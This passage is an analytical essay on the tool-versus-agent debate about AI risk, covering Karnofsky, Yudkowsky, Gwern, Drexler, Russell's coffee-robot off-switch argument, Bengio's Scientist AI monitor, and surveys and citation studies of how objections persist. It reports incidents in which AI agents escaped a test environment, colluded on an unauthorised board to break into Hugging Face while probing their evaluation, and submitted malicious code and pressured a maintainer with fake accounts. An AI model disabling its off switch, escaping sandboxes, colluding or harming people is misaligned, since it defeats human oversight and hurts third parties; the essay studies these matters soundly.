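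Karnofsky mentioned neither Wiener nor Samuel, so judging by his citations, this was a rediscovery. But he had searched the recent literature carefully. He pointed out that Omohundro's 2008 paper builds goals into its definition of AI, so it can't show that AI must have them. He quoted the closest thing to a rebuttal he could find, a post by Yudkowsky, and explained why it fell short. He had also tried the idea out on Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, in a conversation whose transcript GiveWell (2011) put online. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and conceded that the institute had not answered the tool argument in clear writing.

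Karnofsky answered three likely replies in advance. Some people thought that advanced AI would come from programs rewriting themselves and so would have to be an agent, but he saw no reason why that process couldn't stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. Others thought a tool would take dangerous actions to collect data. He answered that it could treat its data as fixed and tell the user what else it needed. Others expected people to build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless would be unlikely to use the institute's safety theory either.

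### What a tool has to do to be useful

Yudkowsky's reply, later the same year, focused on how the calculation and the display would work. No planner can check every possible plan. Even a route planner uses shortcuts, and some of the faster methods guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best one. On harder problems, the plan displayed depends on the shortcuts as well as what the user asked for.

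The user then has to judge the plan. If someone asks why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence that will make a cancer-curing protein, people may have no way to check that the protein folds as promised. Designers could make the tool prefer plans and explanations that people can understand, but it would then be choosing its output for the effect on someone's mind. A program that does this well enough has, in a sense, started to act on the world through its reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter on Karnofsky's post, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool forecasts certain death, and the forecast is so bleak that it causes the patient to die, which makes it accurate and ends the disease at no cost.

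This argument was new, because Wiener had worried about machines that act too fast for anyone to intervene, whereas Yudkowsky was describing a machine that only gives answers. It doesn't show that every tool will manipulate its users, because Karnofsky had stipulated that the display step maximises nothing, and a program that worked that way would not select a forecast for being self-fulfilling. Yudkowsky objected that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase and that nobody had said how to write the program.

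He also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory without a user's approval, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. He thought it unfair to blame the institute for not discussing tools, since John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and many others had thought about AI for decades without seeing tools as the obvious answer.

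The argument continued in the comments, where Karnofsky tried to make his proposal precise with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts its sensory input by combining the predictions of an enormous number of programs, and that nobody could tell what those programs represent, so the tool would have nothing readable to display. Karnofsky thought that ordinary software often solved this kind of problem with a good interface, and he ended by noting that they disagreed about how often. This looks like an empirical crux. Events since have mostly supported Yudkowsky, because developers still struggle to explain why a neural network gives a particular output. Language models can at least produce explanations of their outputs in plain English, though these aren't always true.

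### Would a tool stay a tool?

*Tools want to become agents* argues that even if somebody solves those problems and builds a safe tool, the tool's advice might still lead to an agent. When a user asks for the best plan that their resources allow, that plan may be to let the AI carry out the work, because the AI may be their most useful resource.

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* reaches a similar conclusion from economics. A firm that has a person approve every step will be slower than a rival that doesn't. On Gwern's account, ordinary customers and managers would build agents one convenient step at a time, rather than the reckless racers Karnofsky had pictured. Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its actions can also choose what to learn from and how to spend its computing time. That threatens the fixed set of data that was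 supposed to keep Karnofsky's tool harmless.

The commercial half of this argument has held up better than the half about intelligence. A program that picks its own training examples is taking actions, but that is far from acting freely in the world. For several years the most general AI systems were language models that had learned mainly by predicting a fixed body of text, which is close to the opposite of what Gwern had led readers to expect. But the commercial pressure appeared within weeks of OpenAI opening access to a language model in June 2020, when somebody connected the model to a command line to see whether it could run by itself.

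In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the view these writers all shared, that advanced AI would be one program that might or might not be an agent. He noted that studies of superintelligence usually treated AI as a mind inside a rational agent, and proposed thinking of it as a growing collection of services. One service might design chips, another might test software, and others might help develop new services, so AI research could speed up without any single system improving itself. In a sentence quoted in *Comprehensive AI services*, Drexler allows for agents as one class of product "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress in themselves".

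This partly answers Gwern. A single tool may lose to a single agent, but it doesn't follow that an economy of specialised services would too. But this still leaves open who connects the services. If people find it tedious to pass results from one service to the next, they will want something to do it for them, which would take an agent.

The response to Drexler was also a good example of how to disagree with someone. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) summarises Drexler's view before criticising it. The sceptic who wrote it had talked with Drexler several times and revised the summary after he commented on drafts.

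### A coffee robot on Facebook

The older form of the objection returned later that year in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a *Scientific American* essay by Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. They argued that people fear intelligent machines because they generalise from themselves. Human intelligence evolved in animals that had to survive and compete for rank, so it comes with a drive to dominate. Machines have no such history and would have the drive only if somebody built it in. The essay adds to Samuel's version an explanation of why so many people find the opposite view natural.

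Stuart Russell replied on Facebook with a fuller version of his coffee robot example. The robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off before it does, and it can press a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the person switches the robot off with probability p, leaving the person alone is worth 1 − p on average and pressing the button is worth 1. The robot therefore presses the button whenever p is above zero.

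Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, asked him to respond to this. LeCun answered that the robot's reason to survive disappears once it has delivered the coffee. He said that only a fool would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Designers could add terms to the objective whenever they found a new kind of bad behaviour, much as legislators pass laws, and if that failed, people could build a specialised machine to defeat the rogue one. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would certainly kill people but which nobody would build.

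A little arithmetic shows what each of them has right. If pressing the button carries a penalty c, pressing it is worth 1 − c, so the robot leaves the person alone whenever c is larger than p, the chance of being switched off. A penalty of 1 is practically always enough. If the task is instead n cups, all of which the robot loses if the person switches it off, pressing is the better choice when np is larger than c. With p at 0.01 and c at 1, the robot leaves the person alone for up to 100 cups and disables the person for 101. So LeCun is right that a simple safeguard works for a small, bounded task and that open-ended objectives are the dangerous ones. But somebody has to set the penalty before knowing how large the task will become, and it covers only what that person thought to forbid, so the robot could still lock the kitchen door from the inside without penalty.

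Russell insisted that his example showed only that a machine can have reason to disable people without any built-in drive. LeCun said he had understood this all along and thought it relevant only if designers were both brilliant and foolish. The thread ended without agreement on how hard the safeguards would be to write. Wiener, with his bottle factory, and Samuel, with his thermostat, had disagreed about the same question, and the participants had spent much of the thread getting back to it.

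Zador and LeCun could have started there, since Russell had already used the coffee example against LeCun by name in *Vanity Fair* in 2017, but their *Scientific American* essay left it out. If they had opened with the brakes, the discussion could have been about which brakes work and who inspects them. Facebook comments are also a poor place to keep an argument, and this one is easy to find mainly because Ben Pace copied it to the forum LessWrong.

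The exchange had little visible effect on what LeCun said later. In an interview with *Time* in February 2024, he again traced the drive for domination to evolution, adding that orangutans lack it because they are solitary. He didn't mention the coffee robot or his own better argument about safeguards. LeCun obviously knows the rebuttal and still disagrees, but a reader who first met the argument in *Time* could not tell from the interview that a rebuttal existed. Russell has tried to put the replies where people can find them. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* draws on a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*, which came out at about the time of the Facebook thread.

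### Bengio's scientist

Bengio later became one of the most prominent people warning about AI risk, and in 2025 he revived the idea of an AI without aims. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without acting in it. One part generates theories that could account for the data, and another answers questions by estimating how probable a statement is, given those theories. Both parts track their own uncertainty, so when several theories fit the data, the system should report a range of possibilities instead of a single guess. A few months later Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it.

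Karnofsky had assumed that most software would be a tool unless somebody decided otherwise. Bengio and colleagues make a large concession to the critics. They assume that the usual ways of training AI, by imitating people or pleasing them, tend to produce agents, and that developers will have to work to avoid this. Their design also responds to Yudkowsky's worry about the display. If training rewards the system only for estimating probabilities correctly, it gives the system no incentive to choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Whether training can achieve that is an open research question, and even an honest forecast can influence the event it describes.

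Gwern's argument suggests that nobody will buy such a system when agents are for sale. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this by proposing Scientist AI as a guardrail for other people's agents. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that it will cause harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Scientist AI then doesn't have to outsell the agents, but it does have to keep up with their speed and understand what they are doing. Anyone could also turn it into an agent by asking which action would best achieve some goal and then carrying out the answer, which is the step that separates Karnofsky's two programs.

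### Agents on sale

Companies now sell agents to the general public. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), subscribers paying $20 a month can use OpenAI's personal agents, which browse the web, send email and buy things without waiting for a request. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains this as Gwern would, by saying that users want agents and selling them makes business sense. It also describes how OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and suggests that a screwdriver that plans its way out of the toolbox is no longer just a tool.

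Two larger incidents took place in July 2026. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. In the other, a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and it says no harm resulted.

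A defender of Samuel could still say that these systems produced only what training had put into them. That may be true, but it is no longer reassuring, because the developers neither intended nor foresaw the results. Samuel's own exception for neural networks fits the incidents better than his rule does.

Zador and LeCun's claim about evolution still holds. METR found no sign that the agents attacked Hugging Face out of a wish to dominate anyone. But Russell's point was that AI can do harm without such a wish, and this attack happened without one, at a company with every reason to build good safeguards. LeCun can reply that today's language models are the wrong design, as he has long said, but then his argument applies only to the kind of systems he would like to see built.

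The evidence for Drexler's view is mixed. Agents arrived as products, as he had said they might. But the break-in involved hundreds of separate agents, each with a limited task, that ended up working together. Dividing work among many limited systems therefore doesn't by itself prevent them from coordinating.

Karnofsky's forecast that advanced AI would mostly run as a tool now looks poor. His claim that tools are safer than agents hasn't been refuted, and neither has Bengio's version of it, because all the systems that caused trouble were acting as agents. The security institute's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), gives the claim some support. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When asked about the same attack in a separate conversation, it often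 said the attack would be harmful.

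## What AI researchers who raise these objections have read

LeCun had read Russell's reply and went on making the objection. *Facing AI extinction* describes other AI researchers who dismissed the arguments because they had never encountered them. A few famous exchanges can't show which kind of researcher is more common. Since 2022 several people have tried to find out, either by asking AI researchers what they know and believe or by giving people the arguments and checking whether their views change.

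### An hour each with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, talked to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates found 92 of them among people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the other five through recommendations.

Gates presented the case for worry in stages and asked for a reaction to each. Gates first asked whether people would ever build AI that could do any human job, and three quarters of the researchers said at some point that it would happen. Gates then described an AI chief executive told to maximise profit while trying not to exploit people or run out of money. Engineers find it hard to express such goals in mathematics, so the AI might pursue something slightly different from what its owners meant. The last stage was Omohundro's argument, with a company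 in place of the chess game. The AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. If it needs approval for a plan and its owners want a one-page memo, it can leave out whatever would make them refuse.

Fifty-five researchers called the shutdown argument valid at some point, and six gave no usable answer. Fifty-one rejected it at some point, 36 of them without ever calling it valid, so the other 15 must have done both within the hour. The most common reasons for rejecting it were that nobody would design the AI's objective that way and that people or other AIs would be watching it. LeCun had made a similar point about objectives to Russell, and the point about watching is close to the switch-off objection. Some researchers said that ordinary development would solve the problem of slightly wrong goals or that testing would catch it. Others pointed out that humans don't share one another's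 goals perfectly either.

Only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, though 76% had heard of AI safety in some sense. Many of them therefore raised the standard objections within minutes of first hearing the argument. Objections this easy to think of would keep coming back even if someone kept a good record of the replies.

In the comments on Gates (2022), *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, one reader of the first 11 transcripts thought that many AI researchers knew the AI risk arguments well, and reported that many had read at least part of *Superintelligence*. Gates replied that most of the conference researchers had not heard of alignment, but that the five recommended ones had thought about it unusually hard. People who already argue about AI risk probably meet more researchers like those five, and may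 overestimate what the rest have read.

Many researchers who had never heard of alignment still accepted the arguments. Of the 55 who accepted the argument about slightly wrong goals, 30 had never heard of the field. A little over half of the researchers new to alignment accepted that argument, compared with a little over 60% of the others. Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, concludes that people who had heard of the field were "weakly but fairly robustly" more sympathetic. Believing that AGI will arrive at all mattered more, and was close to a precondition for worrying about it.

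The effect of the conversations is less clear. Of the 58 people with a recorded answer, 24 said they had changed their mind about something, but Gates tended not to ask those who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have done so. Five or six months later, 42 of the 82 who replied to a follow-up email reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 had done something new at work as a result. About 60% of those who had not accepted the argument about goals reported a lasting effect, compared with 45% of those who had. The follow-up had no question about the direction of the change, so some of those who had not accepted the argument may have come to accept it, while others may have found a better objection.

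### Field's survey

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed people about objections drawn from 42 of Gates's interviews. Field used the language model Claude to pick out the objections, turned the top nine into statements to be rated on a five-point scale, and grouped them using Roman Yampolskiy's taxonomy of objections. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 responded.

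Both objections from the preceding sections were common among survey respondents, with 35% agreeing that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly and 37% that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own. Respondents who held one of these beliefs tended to hold the other. In the same survey, 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% must have held both views. Agreeing with an objection on a survey therefore doesn't necessarily mean rejecting the whole argument.

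Field also asked how well people knew four terms from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence. Another was scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people checking them. People who knew these terms well or fairly well agreed with the objections less often:

| Statement | All respondents | Those who knew a related term | Those less familiar with it |
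|---|---|---|---|
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 15% (scalable oversight) | 41% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 29% (instrumental convergence) | 41% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the support for each objection ignorance could explain. If reading caused the whole gap, and everyone had read as much as the better-read group, agreement with the switch-off statement would fall from 35% to 15%, and agreement with the tool statement from 37% to 29%. On that generous assumption, ignorance would account for more than half of the support for the switch-off objection and about a fifth of the support for the tool objection.

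The abstract understates how many of the surveyed researchers had heard of instrumental convergence. It gives the share as 21%, but in the body of the paper that is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or had heard of it but knew nothing more. The table combines these two groups, so at least 37% had heard of the term, and the true figure may be much higher.

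### Why the gap may not come from reading

If 23% of the 111 respondents knew the term "scalable oversight", the better-read group had about 26 people, and the 15% of them who agreed with the switch-off statement were about four people. Some respondents were AI safety researchers, whom Field had recruited mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. The safety researchers' average scores on all nine statements are exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Their average on the switch-off statement was 1.29 out of 5, too low for even one of the seven to have agreed. If all seven knew the term, as seems likely, then without them about four of the remaining 19 better-read respondents agreed, or 21%. That shrinks the gap with the less-read group from 26 points to about 20, and two more better-read respondents agreeing would roughly halve the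 remaining gap.

People's views on AI risk could also influence what they read. Someone who worries about losing control of AI has a reason to read about overseeing it that someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software lacks. The seven safety researchers presumably learned the vocabulary during careers they chose because they were worried.

The correlation isn't strong, either. Field concludes that unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts "strongly correlated" with lower concern, but the correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated is −0.23. Squared, that means familiarity with the term statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The main text also gives figures for only three of the 36 possible comparisons between four terms and nine statements, so these may be among the more striking ones.

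Some of the error could also go in the opposite direction, because knowing a term is a poor measure of whether someone has read a rebuttal. The standard answer to "turn it off" rests on instrumental convergence, but Field's percentages for that objection compare people by their knowledge of scalable oversight. Respondents may also know the argument without knowing its name, since 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Asking respondents directly about the replies might reveal a larger gap or no gap at all.

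Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, a large enough sample to compare well-read sceptics with those who have read little without relying on four people's answers.

### Five minutes of reading

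Field's survey also included a small experiment, which is better evidence about cause and effect than any of the correlations. Each participant rated the statements, read one of four short texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts were Russell's summary of the alignment problem; a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; and an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies. The fourth, used for comparison, was a *Wired* news story that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

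Readers became slightly more worried, but not by enough for Field to rule out chance, and Aschenbrenner's scenario had much the same effect as the news story. This is strong evidence against the idea that researchers object mainly because nobody has told them the argument, since most respondents barely knew the vocabulary and had plenty to learn from the texts.

The experiment could still have missed a modest effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and each spent less than five minutes on it. Field also didn't give anyone a reply to the particular objection they held. A researcher who thinks we could just switch an AI off might be unmoved by a general warning but swayed by the chess robot example.

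But some readers' comments suggest that they had taken in the text and disagreed with it. One called it "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extending a trend line into the future, because the steady growth in transistors per chip described by Moore's law would eventually require transistors smaller than physics allows. These objections could no longer be explained by ignorance of the arguments once the readers had spent five minutes with the text.

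In an earlier pilot study, Gates and Burns (2022, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*) showed introductory readings to 28 machine-learning researchers. The researchers preferred technical pieces by others in their field, and complained that some of the rest were philosophical or speculative and lacked empirical evidence. Two essays popular among people who worry about AI risk, by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, did poorly. Commenters pointed out that the study measured how much researchers liked and agreed with each reading, not whether it changed their minds. The favourite, a series by Jacob Steinhardt, spent little time on AI risk, so researchers may have liked it partly because it didn't emphasize the claims they reject.

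### An evening at Harvard

A newer study, Kestin and Soares's *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), found much larger effects in a very different audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered surveys before and after the event, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%.

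The less people had heard before, the more they moved:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

We would expect this if the arguments persuade people who haven't heard them before. But the respondents had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, given by one of the study's authors, and there was no comparison group. Few were AI researchers, and "expert level" was their own description of how much they had heard about the risk. Some may have given higher answers because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who was urging them to worry.

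A less prominent result doesn't fit well with Field's correlation. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well were no more worried than people who hardly knew them. If reading reliably made people worry, those who knew the arguments well should have been more worried. Either the effect of earlier reading had worn off, or people who come to such a talk are already worried, whatever they have read.

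### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagreed about AI risk mainly because they didn't know the other side's arguments, spending weeks studying those arguments should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an attempt to test this. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and the other two were domain experts. The worried participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

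The sceptical and worried participants spent eight weeks reading background material, writing forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. By the end, the worried group's median had fallen to 20%, while the sceptics' had barely changed, at 0.12%. Many participants said they had changed their forecasts for reasons other than the project's arguments.

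The institute found moderate evidence that the groups hadn't simply misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried position left out the first point in the worried group's own summary, that survival requires many things to go right.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best asked whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics had mostly found the theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said a demonstration would move them. The worried group would worry somewhat less if years of progress produced no such abilities. Still, the institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 1.2 points of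 a 22.7-point gap.

This crux suggests that a sceptic can follow every step of Omohundro's argument about the off switch and still want to see a machine resist being shut down. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of practical evidence these sceptics asked for, although it wasn't a refusal to shut down. A follow-up interview with them would be more useful than another survey of new people.

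The worried participants and the sceptics both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would beat people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median worried participant gave 2045 as the year they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median sceptic gave 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of reasoning about the future. The worried group started from what more intelligent species have done to less intelligent ones.

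The study is weak evidence about the average AI researcher, because it had only 22 participants and the institute chose them for their strong disagreement. Such people may be among the hardest to persuade. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars in other fields who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. The journal version of the AI study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), is presented in its subtitle as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

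People in the debate often attribute their opponents' persistence to motives. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzes arguments about AI risk made on the Lex Fridman podcast, finds six speakers who blame the neglect of AI safety on complacency, self-censorship or denial. Another speaker traces talk of extinction to men's anxiety about their status. Motives may well matter, but speakers still have to answer their opponents' objections.

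### How much ignorance explains

Ignorance of the replies better explains why people repeat objections without mentioning them than why people believe the objections. By a rough count from Field's percentages, about 39 respondents held the switch-off view, and 35 of them were not very familiar with scalable oversight. If people like these wrote an opinion piece, they would seldom mention the earlier exchange, because they don't know about it. AI researchers who repeat an objection are therefore probably often unaware that it has been discussed before, and this may well be the usual case.

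Most objectors would probably keep some version of the objection even if they were given the replies. On the most generous reading of Field's figures, ignorance accounts for a little over half of the support for the off switch and far less of the support for tools without goals. The reading experiment suggests that even these shares are too high. Better records would mainly change what objectors write. More of them would explain why the chess robot doesn't convince them, which would at least give the other side something new to answer.

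Sceptics also can't be blamed for missing replies that nobody has published. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, reports that many of the field's ideas "are not written down anywhere" and circulate in lunchtime conversations at AI labs. But Omohundro published a reply to the off-switch objection in 2008, and Yudkowsky published one to the tool objection in 2012.

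## Who cites whom: forums, journals and the fate of rebuttals in science

A published reply helps only the people who come across it. Scientists have several ways of leading readers from a claim to its critics, including reference lists, indexes that show which later papers cite an earlier one, and journals that print critical letters. The debate about AI risk makes much less use of these, but that may not explain why it repeats itself, because researchers who tracked rebuttals in ordinary science found that most readers there seem to miss them too.

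### Seven fisheries papers and their critics

In 2011 Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington studied seven widely cited papers on fisheries, all from *Science* or *Nature*, that other scientists had rebutted in print. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice*, later work cited the seven papers 2,982 times and their 24 rebuttals 323 times, or about nine to one. The average original received 17 times as many citations per year as the average rebuttal.

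Banobi and colleagues also graded how each citing paper treated the original claim. Papers that didn't cite a rebuttal accepted the claim uncritically, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (2011). Papers that did cite one were neutral on average, even though every rebuttal argued that the original was wrong. Only 5% of the citations were critical, and scientists went on citing the originals as often as before. About 8% of the papers that cited a rebuttal cited it as though it supported the article it disputed, and Banobi and colleagues had to add a category for them. Rebuttals in other journals did better than those in *Science* and *Nature*, perhaps because they averaged 7.2 pages instead of 1.7 and reached people who worked on the subject.

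These figures probably exaggerate how many scientists believed the disputed claims. A disputed 2006 paper projected that all marine fisheries would collapse by 2048. Branch (2013), in *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper*, examined 664 papers that cited it and found that only 11% mentioned the projection. The rest cited it for other reasons, and someone who cites it on biodiversity has little reason to mention a rebuttal of its projection.

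The dispute over the projection went better than the citation counts suggest. In 2009 the projection's author and many of the critics wrote a paper together in which they expected stocks to rebuild in five of ten well-studied ecosystems. A year later a newspaper still ran a report headlined "Fish stocks eaten to extinction by 2050", which mentioned neither the joint paper nor any of the 11 rebuttals.

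### Larger counts

Seven papers from one field are a small sample, but larger studies have found the same pattern. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, collected more than 3,000 critical letters, short articles that criticise a particular paper, from *Nature*, *Science*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and the *Physical Review* journals. They paired each criticised paper with an uncriticised one from the same journal, field and period that had received about as many citations. Over the next three years, the two groups gained citations at about the same rate. In the general journals, only about 10% of the papers that cited a criticised article also cited the letter. In the physics journals, about 15% did, and both shares fell over time. Authors' replies to the letters received even less attention.

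Chen and colleagues think it more likely that most readers never saw the letters than that they saw them and were unmoved. They point out that letters get far fewer mentions in the news and on social media than the papers they criticise, and that scientists do revise their beliefs when somebody shows them a contradictory replication. They also found that papers citing both the article and the letter tend to be close to the article in subject, as one would expect if mainly specialists came across the criticism. That pattern is weak, though. In *Nature*, the average paper citing both ranked at the 59th percentile for similarity, compared with the 50th expected if subject made no difference. Chen and colleagues had no record of who had read what, so their study, like Field's survey of AI researchers, can't cleanly separate people who don't know a rebuttal from people who don't accept it.

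In economics, some rebuttals may go uncited because economists don't accept them. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, found that economists barely cite the critical comments in the *American Economic Review*, even those that diagnose substantive problems. They also surveyed the critics and the original authors, and often found no consensus on whether the original contribution still stood.

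Citing a critique doesn't show that the writer took it in. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (Letrud and Hernes, 2019) examined 613 articles that cited one of three publications, each of which had exposed an academic myth. Of these articles, 468 affirmed the myth anyway, 105 were neutral and only 40 took a negative stance toward it. A sceptic of AI risk who cites a rebuttal may likewise not have engaged with its argument.

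Scientists also overlook earlier work that nobody is disputing. In *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research* (2011), Robinson and Goodman studied 1,523 clinical trials drawn from 227 meta-analyses. A meta-analysis pools the results of trials on the same question, so researchers running the later trials should have known about the earlier ones. For each trial, Robinson and Goodman calculated the share of earlier trials in the same meta-analysis that its report cited, counting only those published more than a year before it. The median was 21%. Of the 1,101 trials with at least five such predecessors, 46% cited one or none.

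The typical report cited two earlier trials, and this number didn't rise as more trials became available. Authors may have cited a couple of earlier trials as a courtesy and then stopped. Robinson and Goodman couldn't tell whether the investigators had considered the uncited trials when planning their own. If they hadn't, some patients may have run risks to answer a question that earlier trials had already answered. Reports published after 2000 cited an average of 2.4 earlier trials, slightly more than the 1.5 before.

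Medicine has better indexes than almost any other field, yet medical researchers still failed to cite most of the relevant trials. So moving the AI risk debate into journals would not by itself do much to stop people repeating old objections.

### AI safety and AI ethics

Research on the dangers of AI is split into two fields. AI safety researchers mostly study how to keep capable systems reliable and under control, while AI ethics researchers mostly study the harm that existing systems do, for example through biased decisions. Some of the best-known objections to the risk debate come from AI ethics, including the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. If researchers in the two fields don't read each other's work, they will miss each other's answers.

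Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms, including "tool AI" and "shutdown problem", and 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to remove false matches, which left 6,442 papers. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. Assigning the same authors to the two fields at random would give about half.

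Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with their own side. These figures are consistent with the 83.1% if the count has only two groups. In that case, researchers with a mixed record, who make up 51% of the network, were either left out of the count or assigned to the side they lean towards, and the 83.1% would make the fields look further apart than they are.

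Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the safety and ethics fields, since the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But the figure was still 86% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so nearly all of this concentration comes from a common feature of academic networks, in which a few people have very many co-authors.

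Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy signal. They acknowledge that co-authorship measures social separation rather than a lack of intellectual exchange. Wiener and Samuel, for example, would count as unconnected because they never wrote a paper together, although each had read the other closely enough to argue with him.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, come closer to the question of who reads whom. They assembled 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they added 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how substantively it discusses the other field's positions and one for how far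 it brings the two fields' concerns together. Counting 3 and 4 as a yes gives four categories:

| Category | Discusses the other field's positions? | Combines both fields' concerns? | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | No | No | about 96% | about 95% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | No | Yes | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | 1.5% | 0.3% |
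| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Disengagement accounted for 95.4% of the papers, leaving only 163 in the other three categories. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scoring can't detect a refusal. A paper on making image classifiers robust to noise counts as disengaged if it never mentions ethics, even though ethics may not be relevant to it. The figure shows how rare serious discussion between the fields is, but not how much more of it there should be.

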